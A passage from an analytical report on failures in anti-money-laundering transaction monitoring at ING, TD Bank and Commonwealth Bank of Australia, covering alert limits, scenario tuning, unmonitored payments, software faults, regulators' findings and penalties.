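The system also monitored each account separately, even when one customer held several. This helps launderers who spread small payments over several accounts, a form of structuring that the prosecutors call smurfing. For example, if a rule raises an alert at €15,000 in cash, a customer could deposit €4,000 into each of five accounts, €20,000 in total, without raising an alert.

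Splitting money across accounts would also have lowered its place in ING's ranking. Suppose a customer has five accounts that usually receive €1,000 each, and now pays in a total of €20,000. If it all goes into one account, that account shows a twentyfold rise, but if it is split equally, each account shows only a fourfold rise. Monitoring by customer removes this advantage, because the customer's total rises from €5,000 to €20,000 however the money is divided. But a ranking by multiples would still place that fourfold rise far down the list, so the bank would also need a rule based on amounts.

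Large cash deposits could raise few alerts or none, as happened with two supposed fruit and vegetable importers that the prosecutors call F and A. F's account received 90 cash deposits totalling €343,035, some of them in €500 notes, without a single alert. A's account received 41 deposits totalling €164,530 and raised one alert, on 1 December 2014, nearly three weeks after the police had sent ING a request about A.

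The prosecutors don't explain why F triggered no alerts. The deposits began when the account opened, so comparing them with the account's history may have shown nothing unusual. One person, whom ING knew to be bankrupt, was authorised to use the accounts of both companies. Monitoring by customer would still have treated F and A as separate, unless the bank also linked accounts by the people who controlled them.

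ING also applied different alert criteria to different customer segments, such as private individuals, small businesses and multinationals. It assigned customers to segments based on information they provided and didn't check later whether their turnover still fitted the segment. A high-risk company could therefore end up under criteria meant for lower-risk ones. Some of the data the system needed was missing.

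### Forty-nine alerts about one company

One company in the small and medium-sized business segment received about €150 million in credit card transfers between May 2010 and the end of 2014. In the press release *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018), the prosecutors describe a scheme to launder money for others on Curaçao, a Dutch Caribbean island. They say the company traded in women's underwear and argue that ING should have seen that the money had little to do with that business.

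The monitoring system raised 49 alerts about this company from 2010 to 2013, or roughly one a month, and ING's employees dismissed all of them almost without investigation. It was unclear from the file who owned the company or what it did. When ING asked, the company gave vague and evasive answers, which ING did little to verify. Another bank was already looking into the company and asked ING about it.

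The first alert came in July 2010, and ING first reported the company to the Financial Intelligence Unit on 1 August 2013. The bank began ending the relationship a year later and closed it shortly after 1 January 2015.

ING would not have caught this company any sooner with a higher daily limit, because the company's alerts were already in the queue. Prosecutors found that ING had too few people to review alerts and that some of them lacked the necessary knowledge and experience. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, investigators who sampled cases that the caps had excluded often found something to report.

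Careless reviews can also distort the figures. In ING's records, the 49 dismissed alerts would have looked like false positives. A manager who measured precision would have concluded that the rule behind them produced mostly false alarms, which is a reason to tighten the limit. There's no evidence that ING's managers reasoned this way.

In another case, ING linked 15 mobile payment terminals to the account of a one-man business that supposedly sold building materials. The owner used them in Suriname, where customers paid by card, ostensibly for goods, and received cash. More than €9 million passed through the account. ING blocked the terminals in April 2015, but in September it asked the owner whether he wanted to keep the account, and he chose to close it.

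### Why nobody can count the missed cases

The prosecutors concluded that ING had missed a significant number of signals of laundering and corruption, but they could not say how many, partly because ING never sampled the alerts that the limits excluded. According to an internal memo, "For years we have only monitored the tip of the iceberg". Samples of the remaining alerts, according to the same memo, could have shown how well the monitoring worked, and could or should have led to changes. The prosecutors also found that ING did not examine how effective its monitoring was at any time from 2010 to 2016.

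The other reason is that the system recorded no results. To find out which accounts it would have flagged without the limits, ING would have to reload the old transactions and run the rules again. The prosecutors put the number of transactions at "hundreds of millions", which seems far too low. That is only about a month of payments at the 2017 rate, and seven years at that rate would come to more than 28 billion. The true total is probably smaller, as volumes may have grown over the period, but it must still run to billions.

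A full count was therefore hardly practical, but an estimate might have been. U.S. Bank's look-back review covered selected periods, and ING could in principle have reloaded data from a few sample months and had experienced staff review the alerts. That would have been slow and expensive, and old files often lack the information needed to judge a payment. Sampling a few excluded alerts each week as they arose would have cost much less.

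U.S. Bank tested what its alert limits were missing, and prosecutors later used the written results against it. ING had no such figures. Its managers could see how many alerts their staff had cleared, but they had no measure that would have worsened when they lowered a limit.

In their press release, the prosecutors accuse ING of failing to stop the laundering of "hundreds of millions of euros". The four cases they investigated in detail total roughly €200 million, including the bribes. But according to the statement of facts, nobody can determine how much money criminals laundered through the bank. The prosecutors' figure is best read as a minimum, because it is based on cases that had come to light in other ways, mostly through police work and the media.

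### The settlement

ING paid €775 million in September 2018 to settle allegations that it had broken the anti-money-laundering law and committed culpable money laundering, an offence that doesn't require intent to launder. The total was a €675 million fine plus the €100 million that prosecutors calculated ING had saved by employing too few compliance staff, or about €14 million a year over seven years. The prosecutors chose a fine large enough to deter a bank of ING's size, and took into account that ING had cooperated and had begun fixing the problems.

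Prosecutors charged no individuals. The business, compliance and internal audit departments shared responsibility, none of them oversaw the whole, and senior managers were not fully aware of how serious the shortcomings were. Under Dutch law, prosecuting managers personally would have required proof that they knew of the offences and deliberately caused them or failed to stop them.

The Dutch central bank had warned ING repeatedly. It issued a formal instruction in 2008, placed the private banking division under an order backed by penalty payments in 2015, and reported faults in the transaction monitoring in 2016. ING chose the limits on alerts deliberately, but the prosecutors offer no comparable evidence that anyone chose the ranking or the account-by-account monitoring to reduce the workload. Those may have been poor designs that nobody tested.

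ING acknowledged "serious shortcomings" and said it "sincerely regrets" that customers had been able to misuse their accounts, according to DutchNews.nl's *ING lax on money laundering, agrees €775m out-of-court settlement* (2018). It also took measures against several current and former senior employees, including suspensions and withheld bonuses.

### ING's monitoring since then

ING said in its 2025 annual report that it had completed a multi-year programme to improve its customer checks and transaction monitoring, and that its focus had moved to "maintaining operational effectiveness". It also described a separate system of independent model validation. The report's discussion of financial crime gives no detection rate or estimate of missed cases, so an outsider can't tell how much more of it the bank now catches.

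We learn little about that from recent enforcement and court decisions either. The Hungarian National Bank's *Decision No H-PM-I-B-16/2025* (2025) closed an investigation into ING's Hungarian branch with measures and fines under anti-money-laundering rules, but this concerned a different part of the bank. Transport Online's *ING mag bankrekeningen transportbedrijf beëindigen na vragen over betalingen aan onderaannemers* (2026) reports that an Amsterdam court allowed ING to drop a transport company and its former director as customers. ING had been unable to establish what work subcontractors had done for the company, and the court did not require the bank to prove laundering. ING treated this company much more strictly than the one in the Curaçao case, but a bank can be strict with the customers it examines and still overlook others.

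The European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial institutions, and ING (2026) sees a "strong likelihood" that it will be one of them. The bank expects the authority to have its full powers by 1 January 2028.

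## TD Bank: tuning to cut alerts while most payments went unmonitored

TD Bank kept its analysts' workload down by leaving most payments out of its monitoring system and by changing its monitoring scenarios almost only in ways that produced fewer alerts. It also checked a popular new payment service with rules written for much larger transfers. The American filings don't describe an alert cap. TD is the tenth-largest bank in the United States, with more than 1,100 branches along the East Coast, and belongs to the Toronto-Dominion Bank of Canada. In October 2024 it became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

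TD accepted the main facts as true in a statement attached to its plea agreement with the Department of Justice. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) contains more of the bank's internal messages and test results, but TD neither admitted nor denied the details that appear only in that order.

### Payments that no scenario examined

TD installed its monitoring software in 2008 with the vendor's ready-made scenarios. According to FinCEN, the bank didn't consider whether they suited its products and risks. From about 2011 the system ignored all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), an electronic network that carries wages, benefits and bill payments. It also ignored most checks, transfers between accounts at TD and many other types of transaction. The Department of Justice calculated the percentages left unmonitored over a little more than six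 years, which also show roughly how much the system did check.

| January 2018 to April 2024 | Not monitored | Monitored (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | 14.6 billion (92%) | about 1.3 billion (8%) |
| Value | $18.3 trillion (74%) | about $6.4 trillion (26%) |
| Average transaction | about $1,250 | about $5,000 |

The department describes the unmonitored payments as a mix of lower and higher risks, and many must have been ordinary wages and electricity bills, so the 92% doesn't measure how much laundering TD missed. A bank could reasonably exclude some types of payment after examining the risk. But TD never systematically reviewed its exclusions after 2008, although it kept adding products and customers.

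The U.S. Department of Justice calls the exclusions intentional. The evidence for this is weaker for 2008 than for later years, when some managers knew about the gap and left it open. In 2012 TD raised its risk rating for domestic ACH transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed scenarios to close the gap, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and check monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, also without success.

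Others may have believed that the system covered these payments. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly reported "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic transfers, according to FinCEN. Later assessments reported that the system covered ACH, but it covered only the small international portion. Nobody had traced which types of transaction reached the system. After a regulator found the gap, TD replied that it had historically rated ACH as low risk, but later couldn't find documents to support this.

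A gap like this doesn't affect precision, and below-threshold testing can't reveal it, because no scenario applied to these payments. To find it, the bank needed to list every type of transaction it processed and match each one to the scenarios that examined it.

TD finally did this while preparing to replace its software. In August 2023 a manager who saw the comparison wrote, "WOW, there is a significant difference". One presentation showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month, an increase of 123%. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the future volume. Executives saw at least four such presentations by February 2024, but according to FinCEN, they added no temporary controls and didn't tell any regulator. TD began to act only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps.

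Some payments also went unmonitored by accident. In July 2023 TD discovered that about 7% of its outgoing international wires in the previous month had "US" in the country field instead of their real destination, so monitoring scenarios for high-risk countries missed some of them. The bank thought the error might go back ten years. There is no sign that anyone made the error deliberately or benefited from it.

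### Tuning in one direction

According to the Department of Justice, TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the department's starting date may be slightly too early. In both accounts, TD went about seven years without adding a scenario. Staff proposed six between 2017 and 2021, but the bank introduced none of them in that time.

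The few changes TD made to its scenarios "almost exclusively" reduced the number of alerts, and the department says this was intentional. For example, TD kept an up-to-date list of high-risk countries but effectively monitored only a subset, which it called "high high risk countries". It added no countries to the subset after 2013, though executives removed many. In 2018, internal auditors pointed out that the scenarios used an outdated list. At a later meeting, senior managers concluded that only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives" had approval to proceed.

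According to FinCEN, staff could in practice remove countries that were no longer high-risk but couldn't add new ones. A review of the cash machine scenarios found that adding all the missing countries would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. The staff recommended updating the list and changing another setting to limit the alerts. The Dominican Republic and Jamaica stayed off the monitored list until at least December 2023, although employees had repeatedly found suspicious cash machine activity involving such countries.

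Under an approval rule like TD's, a bank can't correct a threshold that is too high. When a bank raises a threshold, the new alerts are a subset of the old ones. If $A_n$ is the set of accounts flagged after the *n*th change, and the set of reportable accounts stays the same, then

$$A_{n+1}\subseteq A_n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{recall}_{n+1}\le \text{recall}_n.$$

Under this rule, recall can fall but can't rise. In the earlier invented example, the rule would allow raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one but forbid lowering it again, even though lowering it would catch 300 more reportable accounts. It would even allow a threshold so high that no account reached it. Each change might look sensible on its own, especially to a manager with a long queue of alerts.

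FinCEN also found that TD's early tuning concentrated on the share of alerts that led to suspicious activity reports, banks' usual measure of precision. In 2015 model validators called the tuning methods statistically inadequate, and the bank adopted new ones. In 2017 they recommended paying attention "not only to avoiding false positives but also to capturing true positives". TD eventually began reviewing its scenarios with this in mind, but by 2020 half of the mandatory reviews had been outstanding for three years.

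TD had good reasons to reduce false positives. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff struggled to focus on risky customers and transactions. For example, the bank applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company and a business with one owner. A threshold low enough to detect laundering through a corner shop would constantly flag a large manufacturer. Separate thresholds could have reduced the useless alerts and caught more crime, but they required the kind of development work TD kept postponing.

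The bank blamed its technology. It began upgrading the monitoring software in late 2016 and expected to finish by October 2017, but the work took until December 2019. It paused changes to scenarios during the upgrade, and again when it decided to switch to another vendor, whose replacement did not start going live until August 2024. These delays explain some of the missing scenarios, since deleting a rule is easier than writing one. But managers also turned down a request for more computer memory during the upgrade because of the cost, and they judged the country changes by alert numbers rather than technical difficulty.

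TD also switched off some scenarios that it meant to restore, then left them off for years. In 2011 it paused several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to test and recalibrate them, but they stayed off until late 2022. In 2013, because of data problems, it removed two scenarios for funnel accounts, which receive money in one place and pay it out in another. Staff knew that these scenarios had produced reports useful to the police. Employees later asked for one of them back, but "no one was willing", according to a message that FinCEN quotes.

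### The Zelle threshold

In April 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone. Its customers made about 300 million Zelle payments by the end of 2023, worth more than $75 billion, or roughly $250 each. In August 2020 the bank began monitoring personal Zelle payments with two existing scenarios for wire transfers. According to the Department of Justice, these flagged only deposits of more than $10,000 or transfers of more than $9,000 over five days. Personal customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days. The department therefore concludes that the scenarios were set to detect activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle".

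This is nearly right. A customer who can receive only $10,000 in 30 days can't receive more than that in five. But the alert threshold for money sent was below the monthly cap. FinCEN adds that Zelle had a daily limit of $2,500 and that the scenarios counted five business days, with an alert at $9,000 or more. A customer could therefore trigger an alert by sending the daily maximum four days in a row. The following invented customers all stay within the daily and monthly limits.

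| Payments sent through Zelle (invented) | Highest total in five business days | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 a day for four days | $10,000 | Yes |
| $2,500 a day for three days, then $2,500 two weeks later | $7,500 | No |
| 20 payments of $80 a day for five days | $8,000 | No |
| $500 every business day for four weeks | $2,500 | No |

To raise an alert through Zelle alone, a customer had to send at least 90% of a month's allowance within about a week. Anyone could avoid this by waiting a few days. The scenarios also covered wires, so a customer who used both could have crossed the threshold. It is unclear from the filings whether the limits applied only to money sent. If they did, someone collecting from many senders could have received more than $10,000. But TD expected the scenarios to raise fewer than ten alerts a month, while its customers made almost four million Zelle payments in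 an average month.

Suspicious Zelle activity typically involves many small payments, like those of the third customer in the table. One TD employee observed that it "gets lost in the much bigger $ wire category". In May 2021 an analyst investigated possible human trafficking that a colleague had noticed. Many of the accounts had used Zelle or similar services, and none of this activity had raised an automated alert.

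The bank used wire scenarios partly because it couldn't or wouldn't write new ones, and cost and workload clearly influenced this. In August 2020 TD dropped a plan to add Zelle to some terrorist-financing scenarios because an analysis predicted too many alerts. Staff asked for a dedicated scenario that October, and the analysis took until November 2021. Managers then replied that new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. TD introduced the scenario in February 2023, after learning that regulators and law enforcement were investigating.

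In July 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was true, but the scenario could catch little. An examiner who checked only whether each product had a scenario would have missed this, because discovering it required comparing the scenario's thresholds with the payment limits. TD's customers also moved more than $100 billion through Venmo, PayPal and similar services, for which the bank had no specific scenarios.

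### The flat budget and the missing tests

TD Bank Group expected each department to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm" or "zero expense growth paradigm". The policy applied to anti-money-laundering work even as the bank grew. Spending on the US programme was lower in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%, according to the Department of Justice. In a 2019 email to the executive responsible for the budget, the group's head of anti-money-laundering acknowledged a "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed essentially flat.

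In their annual self-assessments, that officer and the head of US compliance both took credit for working within the flat cost paradigm "without compromising risk appetite". FinCEN sees this as a sign that the pay system discouraged necessary spending. The officers could show from the accounts that costs had stayed flat, but to show that the bank was taking no more risk than it intended, they needed evidence about missed cases, which TD had almost stopped collecting.

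In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Department of Justice, partly over abandoned threshold tests. The TD filing doesn't name the bank, but the date and details match U.S. Bank. TD's senior compliance executives knew about the case. One of them, who took charge of US compliance the following year, assured an oversight committee that TD did a lot of analysis below the threshold "for each one of our scenarios". She said the other bank, by contrast, had "either ignored or discontinued" such tests.

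But by the beginning of 2018, TD had effectively stopped them too, because of limited resources and competing priorities. From 2018 through 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. The safeguard the executive described to the committee was therefore barely operating. The department doesn't accuse her of lying, and she may have been describing the policy rather than the practice.

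U.S. Bank's staff could point to test results when they asked for more investigators, while TD's staff had to argue from individual cases and general concerns against a specific cost figure. At a meeting in August 2019, executives looked for "opportunities to reduce expenses for 2020" and postponed a project to develop scenarios because it meant "new data and a lot of work effort". They also postponed a manual monitoring project, and the bank never completed either one.

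TD made some exceptions to the budget rule. It hired more staff in 2020, allowed overtime and brought its backlog of alerts under control. But it had fewer anti-money-laundering employees in 2022 than in 2020, although alerts were still rising. The staff had trouble keeping up even though most payments were unmonitored and many scenarios were missing, so every proposal to detect more crime looked like a threat to the budget.

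### Launderers who chose TD

In October 2021, a technology manager on TD's anti-money-laundering team asked a colleague what "the bad guys" thought of the bank. The colleague replied "Easy target" and mentioned the old monitoring scenarios. The Department of Justice describes three networks that together laundered more than $670 million through TD.

The largest network belonged to Da Ying Sze. Between January 2018 and February 2021 it moved about $474 million through the bank, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. Sze gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. He had tried many financial institutions and laundered most of his money through TD because, he later said, its policies and procedures were "by far the most permissive".

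A second network, which claimed to trade in gold, diamonds and jewellery, deposited more than $122 million in cash into one TD account without triggering an automated alert. The cash scenario that TD had paused in 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts on this account, and another 271 on business accounts that Sze's network controlled. The second network then moved about $120 million to its other TD accounts through internal transfers, which the bank's scenarios for fast-moving money didn't cover. TD first reported the network after law enforcement contacted the bank in April 2022.

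The extra alerts might not have been enough to stop Sze, because TD's staff already had plenty of warnings about him. Branch employees had referred his network to the investigations team, and the bank filed suspicious activity reports that covered about 70% of the network's suspicious activity but left out Sze himself. The overstretched team then told branches that, for a time, they needn't send further referrals about certain customers, including the network. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. Internal reports in 2020 repeatedly listed companies linked to Sze among the largest users of cash and bank checks. The head of US compliance didn't read these reports carefully, because she wrongly assumed that other executives received them too. According to FinCEN, her only comment in this period was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

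The third network moved $39 million to Colombia by depositing it in TD accounts and withdrawing it from Colombian cash machines. About 70% of the money it sent to Colombia went through TD. In September 2019 managers acknowledged that other banks had introduced safeguards against this method and that criminals were turning to TD as a result. Compliance staff discussed stricter branch policies, but the bank abandoned the changes because they might harm the "customer experience" and require more employees. Withdrawals in Colombia from all TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

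Besides having weak monitoring, TD attracted launderers because it charged low fees for foreign withdrawals, issued too many debit cards and employed people who took bribes to open accounts. Launderers couldn't see the bank's thresholds, but they could tell whether a bank questioned their deposits or closed their accounts, and they could move their business accordingly.

This kind of selection can make a weak bank look better. Suppose five banks each have 100 laundering customers. Four catch 70 each and the fifth catches 40. Half of the launderers at the four stricter banks then move to the fifth, which now has 300. If its recall stays at 40%, it catches 120, three times as many as before, and its managers can point to a large increase in suspicious activity reports. It also misses 180 instead of 60. Across all five banks, the number caught falls from 320 to 260, although no bank has changed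 its monitoring scenarios. A bank that estimates the harm of a higher threshold from its past customers will therefore tend to underestimate it.

### Penalties and repairs

TD agreed to a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452.4 million, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The agencies credited some payments against others, so the total was less than the sum of these amounts but still more than $3 billion. The bank also received five years' probation and independent monitors.

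The OCC (2024) restricted the bank's growth and added a measure to make sure it spent enough on repairs, which directly counters the flat budget. FinCEN ordered a review of the bank's data management and a look-back review. Before the look-back, FinCEN had already identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD had failed to report. Because that figure is so early, its small size relative to the $18.3 trillion that went unmonitored is weak evidence of how much the bank missed.

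In July 2026, two former employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). The $434 billion limit on the US bank's assets was still in force in May 2026 (American Banker, *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*).

TD spent $507 million on the repairs in its 2025 financial year (American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*). It spent another $561 million in 2026 and expects to spend between $350 million and $400 million in 2027, when it plans to complete its own list of improvements (BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026)). The bank is now turning to validation, which includes checks by its internal auditors that the changes work. An executive said in February that artificial intelligence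 and machine learning play a key role in the programme (PYMNTS's *TD Bank Scales AI to Fix AML Program* (2026)).

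## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: rules that missed a new code and a blank field

In late 2012, two software changes at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia stopped some detection rules from working. Neither change had anything to do with money laundering. One corrected a message that customers saw online, and the other was meant to catch dishonest staff. The bank took 20 months to notice one fault and 33 months to notice the other, which it found only because the regulator asked about two missing reports.

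That regulator is AUSTRAC, the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre, which is also the country's financial intelligence agency. It sued the bank, Australia's largest, in August 2017. Ten months later the two sides agreed on a statement of facts, which the bank attached to its press release, *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). The statement was negotiated, like the settlements with the other banks. But shareholders also sued, and their case went to trial, where a judge examined the emails and heard witnesses about the same events.

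### The deposit machines

In May 2012 the bank began installing Intelligent Deposit Machines, ATMs that also accept cash and cheque deposits. The machine counts the notes and credits the account at once, and the money can then go straight to another account, including one abroad. Customers could pay in up to 200 notes at a time (A$20,000 in hundred-dollar notes) as often as they liked. They needed a card to start the machine, but it could be from any bank, and the machine couldn't identify the person using it.

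| Period | Machines | Cash deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 5 | A$0.87 million |
| June to November 2012 | 5 rising to 58 | A$89 million |
| January to June 2016 | 602 rising to 711 | A$5.81 billion |
| May 2017 | 805 | about A$1.7 billion |

The bank's programme required it to assess the money-laundering risk of any new way of taking deposits. It overlooked this step for its new deposit machines and relied on an assessment of ordinary cash machines, which were much less risky. It did plan how to report large deposits.

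### A third transaction code

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC within ten business days. Like American currency transaction reports, these threshold transaction reports require no judgement, so Commonwealth Bank left them to software. Each deposit at a machine received a transaction code. The reporting program searched the bank's records for two codes, 5022 for cash and 4013 for deposits that included a cheque, and generated a report if the cash in a matching deposit came to at least A$10,000. This process worked when the bank tested it at the launch of the machines.

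In June 2012 staff noticed that online banking showed an error message after some cash deposits. They fixed this in November by giving certain cash deposits a third code, 5000, but nobody added the new code to the reporting program's list. A deposit of A$12,000 that would have produced a report in October could now go unreported, although the law had not changed.

This lasted from 5 November 2012 to 1 September 2015 and delayed 53,506 reports on deposits worth A$624.7 million. Of those reports, 1,656 concerned transactions or accounts connected with money laundering syndicates under police investigation.

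The program's design made this kind of error hard to see. It reported only deposits whose codes were on its list, so it skipped any deposit with a new code by default. If it had instead reported every large machine deposit except those with listed non-cash codes, a code missing from the list might have produced some unnecessary reports, which AUSTRAC or the bank could have noticed.

The missing reports made up about 95% of those due from the machines but only 2.3% of all the bank's threshold reports, most of which came from its branches, so the bank-wide total would have shown little sign of a problem. A random sample of 30 large cash transactions from the whole bank would have included none with a missing report about half the time, since $0.977^{30}\approx 0.5$, whereas a sample of two large machine deposits would almost certainly have included one. The percentages also imply that the machines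 produced only about 2,800 timely reports in almost three years, or fewer than 100 a month, while the cash deposited in them rose sharply.

### Two deposits in 2013

The bank came close to finding the fault in 2013. In August, a compliance executive preparing for an AUSTRAC inspection asked whether the bank was reporting large cash deposits made at the machines. The Federal Court of Australia's 2024 judgment in the shareholders' case traces the emails that followed. In September, colleagues assured the executive that there was no problem, but staff also picked two deposits to check, one of A$10,000 and one of A$10,500. On 10 October, an analyst found that neither had produced a report and both had code 5000.

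The analyst wrote that the reporting program was "performing as expected", because 5000 wasn't one of its codes. He added that if 5000 should have counted as cash, "that's a bigger issue". He left that question to the team responsible for the machines, and nobody seems to have answered it.

The program was working as written, but neither of the two teams involved checked whether its instructions still covered every cash deposit. The judge found that nobody at the bank understood at that point that reportable deposits were going unreported, but that further investigation would probably have revealed it. AUSTRAC's inspectors spent two days at the bank that November and told it they had found "nothing systemic". Most of the 53,506 deposits probably came later, as the machines became more common.

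### How AUSTRAC noticed

On 7 August 2015 the bank sent AUSTRAC a suspicious matter report, the Australian equivalent of a suspicious activity report. It mentioned two machine deposits large enough to also need threshold reports. AUSTRAC couldn't find those reports and asked the bank about them on 11 August. The bank couldn't find them either and traced the problem to code 5000. By 8 September it had corrected the program and told AUSTRAC, and by 24 September it had filed all the missing reports.

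The comparison worked because different processes produced the two kinds of report. Monitoring rules or an employee's suspicion triggered suspicious matter reports, and both still covered deposits with the new code. A deposit that belonged in both sets of reports but appeared in only one therefore exposed the fault.

AUSTRAC could perhaps have noticed the missing threshold reports sooner, since the bank had been filing suspicious matter reports about the machines since March 2014. But launderers often keep each deposit under A$10,000, and deposits that small don't require a threshold report, so the lack of one doesn't indicate a fault. According to AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017), the machines took A$44.8 million in cash for accounts that later featured in criminal proceedings. Deposits below the limit made up A$26.8 million of that, which still left about A$18 million in larger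 ones. One customer linked to one syndicate accounted for 504 of the late reports.

A comparison like this can't show everything a bank misses. If a launderer makes small deposits that neither the software nor the staff flag, both sets of reports omit them, so comparing the reports won't reveal them.

### The blank account type

The second fault began on about 20 October 2012, about two weeks before the first. The bank was trying to improve its detection of fraud by employees, according to the judgment on the shareholders' appeal, *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (Murphy, Moshinsky and Button, 2025). New software searched for accounts connected with staff, for example through a shared address or telephone number, and merged the results into the Financial Crime Platform, which ran the monitoring rules. For some accounts, the merge also left an unrelated field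 blank, which recorded whether the account was personal or commercial.

Some monitoring rules treated personal and commercial accounts differently. A hypothetical rule might raise an alert when a personal account receives more than A$20,000 in cash in a week, or a commercial account more than A$200,000. If the account type is blank, neither condition applies, so no amount of cash triggers an alert. TD Bank had the opposite weakness because it applied the same dollar thresholds to large companies and one-person businesses. Separate rules are better, but they depend on more data, so they can fail in more ways.

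The fault affected 778,370 accounts, about 15 for every employee. That number overstates the damage somewhat, because roughly a quarter of the accounts were inactive and 54,357 had the fault for less than a month. Sanctions screening continued for all the affected accounts, and only some also lost the rules that covered all of a customer's accounts together. But 73,716 accounts had the fault for more than two years.

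An employee who was writing new monitoring rules found the blanks in June 2014 and listed them in an email as one of seven problems with the data. The bank rated the problem "Medium Impact" in its risk register. In September it stopped the merge from creating new blanks, but it relied largely on routine updates to fill the existing ones.

| | New transaction code | Blank account type |
|---|---|---|
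| Began | 5 November 2012 | About 20 October 2012 |
| Found | August 2015, after AUSTRAC's question | About 16 June 2014, by an employee |
| Cause fixed | By 8 September 2015 | About 19 September 2014 |
| Fully repaired | 24 September 2015 | 12 October 2015 or 27 September 2016 |

According to the agreed statement, the bank finished the second repair on 12 October 2015. Murphy and colleagues report that it finished the active accounts by 30 November 2015 and the inactive ones, which it had to correct by hand, by 27 September 2016. AUSTRAC's claim gives the same dates as Murphy and colleagues and cites a letter from the bank, so those dates are probably more accurate. In either case, the bank finished the repair more than a year after it had fixed the cause. Both sides agreed that the bank should have investigated the effect on its monitoring and repaired it sooner.

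The bank could remedy the first fault by running the corrected program over its stored records. It had no comparable remedy for the second, because deciding whether a payment is suspicious takes judgement and often depends on what the customer was doing at the time. In the penalty judgment, *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited*, Yates (2018) concluded that the number of unmonitored transactions "cannot be known".

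The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had warned of this kind of gap in February 2011, when it found that the bank did not reconcile its monitoring with the systems that supplied the data. Metro Bank and Starling Bank in Britain also had trouble with missing data. But counting records would not have revealed the Commonwealth Bank's second fault, because the account records did reach the monitoring system. The bank also needed to check that the fields its rules relied on were not blank.

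### Rating the risk by the reports produced

The bank first formally assessed the laundering risk of the machines in July 2015, after police inquiries. It rated the risk high but considered its transaction monitoring "working well", and added no new controls. AUSTRAC asked about the missing reports two weeks later.

In July 2016 the bank reassessed the machines. It rated their inherent risk high but their residual risk, the risk left after controls, low. It gave the low rating partly because it was filing suspicious matter reports about machine deposits, which it took as evidence that its monitoring was identifying suspicious transactions.

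The reports showed that the monitoring detected some suspicious activity, but not how much it missed. A rise in reports would not have shown this either, because it could have come from better detection or from more laundering. To justify a low rating, the bank could have checked a sample of machine deposits that had raised no alert.

Commonwealth Bank filed 264 suspicious matter reports about the 130 customers in AUSTRAC's case, but it admitted that on 149 occasions it had filed such a report late or not at all.

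Filing a report also does not by itself stop the money from moving. In April 2015 the bank reported 16 accounts that a syndicate was using to send cash to Hong Kong. According to AUSTRAC's claim, the machines accepted another A$9.24 million in deposits to 15 of those accounts by the end of June. The bank later agreed that in some cases staff had considered only whether to file a report and had taken no further measures against the customer.

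AUSTRAC warned banks in December 2015 that deposit machines without daily limits were a "significant vulnerability". The Commonwealth Bank introduced its first limits in November 2017, after AUSTRAC sued it. In April 2018 it capped cash deposits through the machines at A$10,000 a day for most accounts.

### No deliberate breach, and a record penalty

The bank and AUSTRAC agreed that none of the breaches resulted from a deliberate intention to break the law, and Yates accepted this. The code error had no obvious benefit for the bank, because software produced the threshold reports and losing some of them saved hardly any work. That makes the error hard to describe as proxy optimization. The blank field did reduce alerts, but there is no sign that anyone wanted fewer alerts or delayed the repair to keep the number down.

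One of the other breaches did come from a deliberate policy. The bank's monitoring team chose not to file a new suspicious matter report if it had reported similar activity on the same account in the previous three months. The team mistakenly believed the law allowed this, and the policy led to 40 late or missing reports. It resembles U.S. Bank's 90-day block on repeat alerts.

In June 2018 the court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million, the sum the two sides had proposed. The late threshold reports accounted for A$125 million of this, the monitoring fault for A$100 million, and the missing risk assessments and controls for A$180 million. The rest was for failures in reporting suspicious matters and checking customers. According to AUSTRAC, it was the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history at the time. Beach (2020), in *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v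 Westpac Banking Corporation*, later ordered Westpac to pay A$1.3 billion.

The shareholders argued that the bank should have told the stock market about its failures before AUSTRAC sued. They lost at trial. The appeal court found that the bank had broken its disclosure duties but dismissed their individual claims for compensation. In February 2026 the High Court of Australia agreed to hear a further appeal, according to Zonia Holdings' *Appellants' Joint Chronology* (2026).

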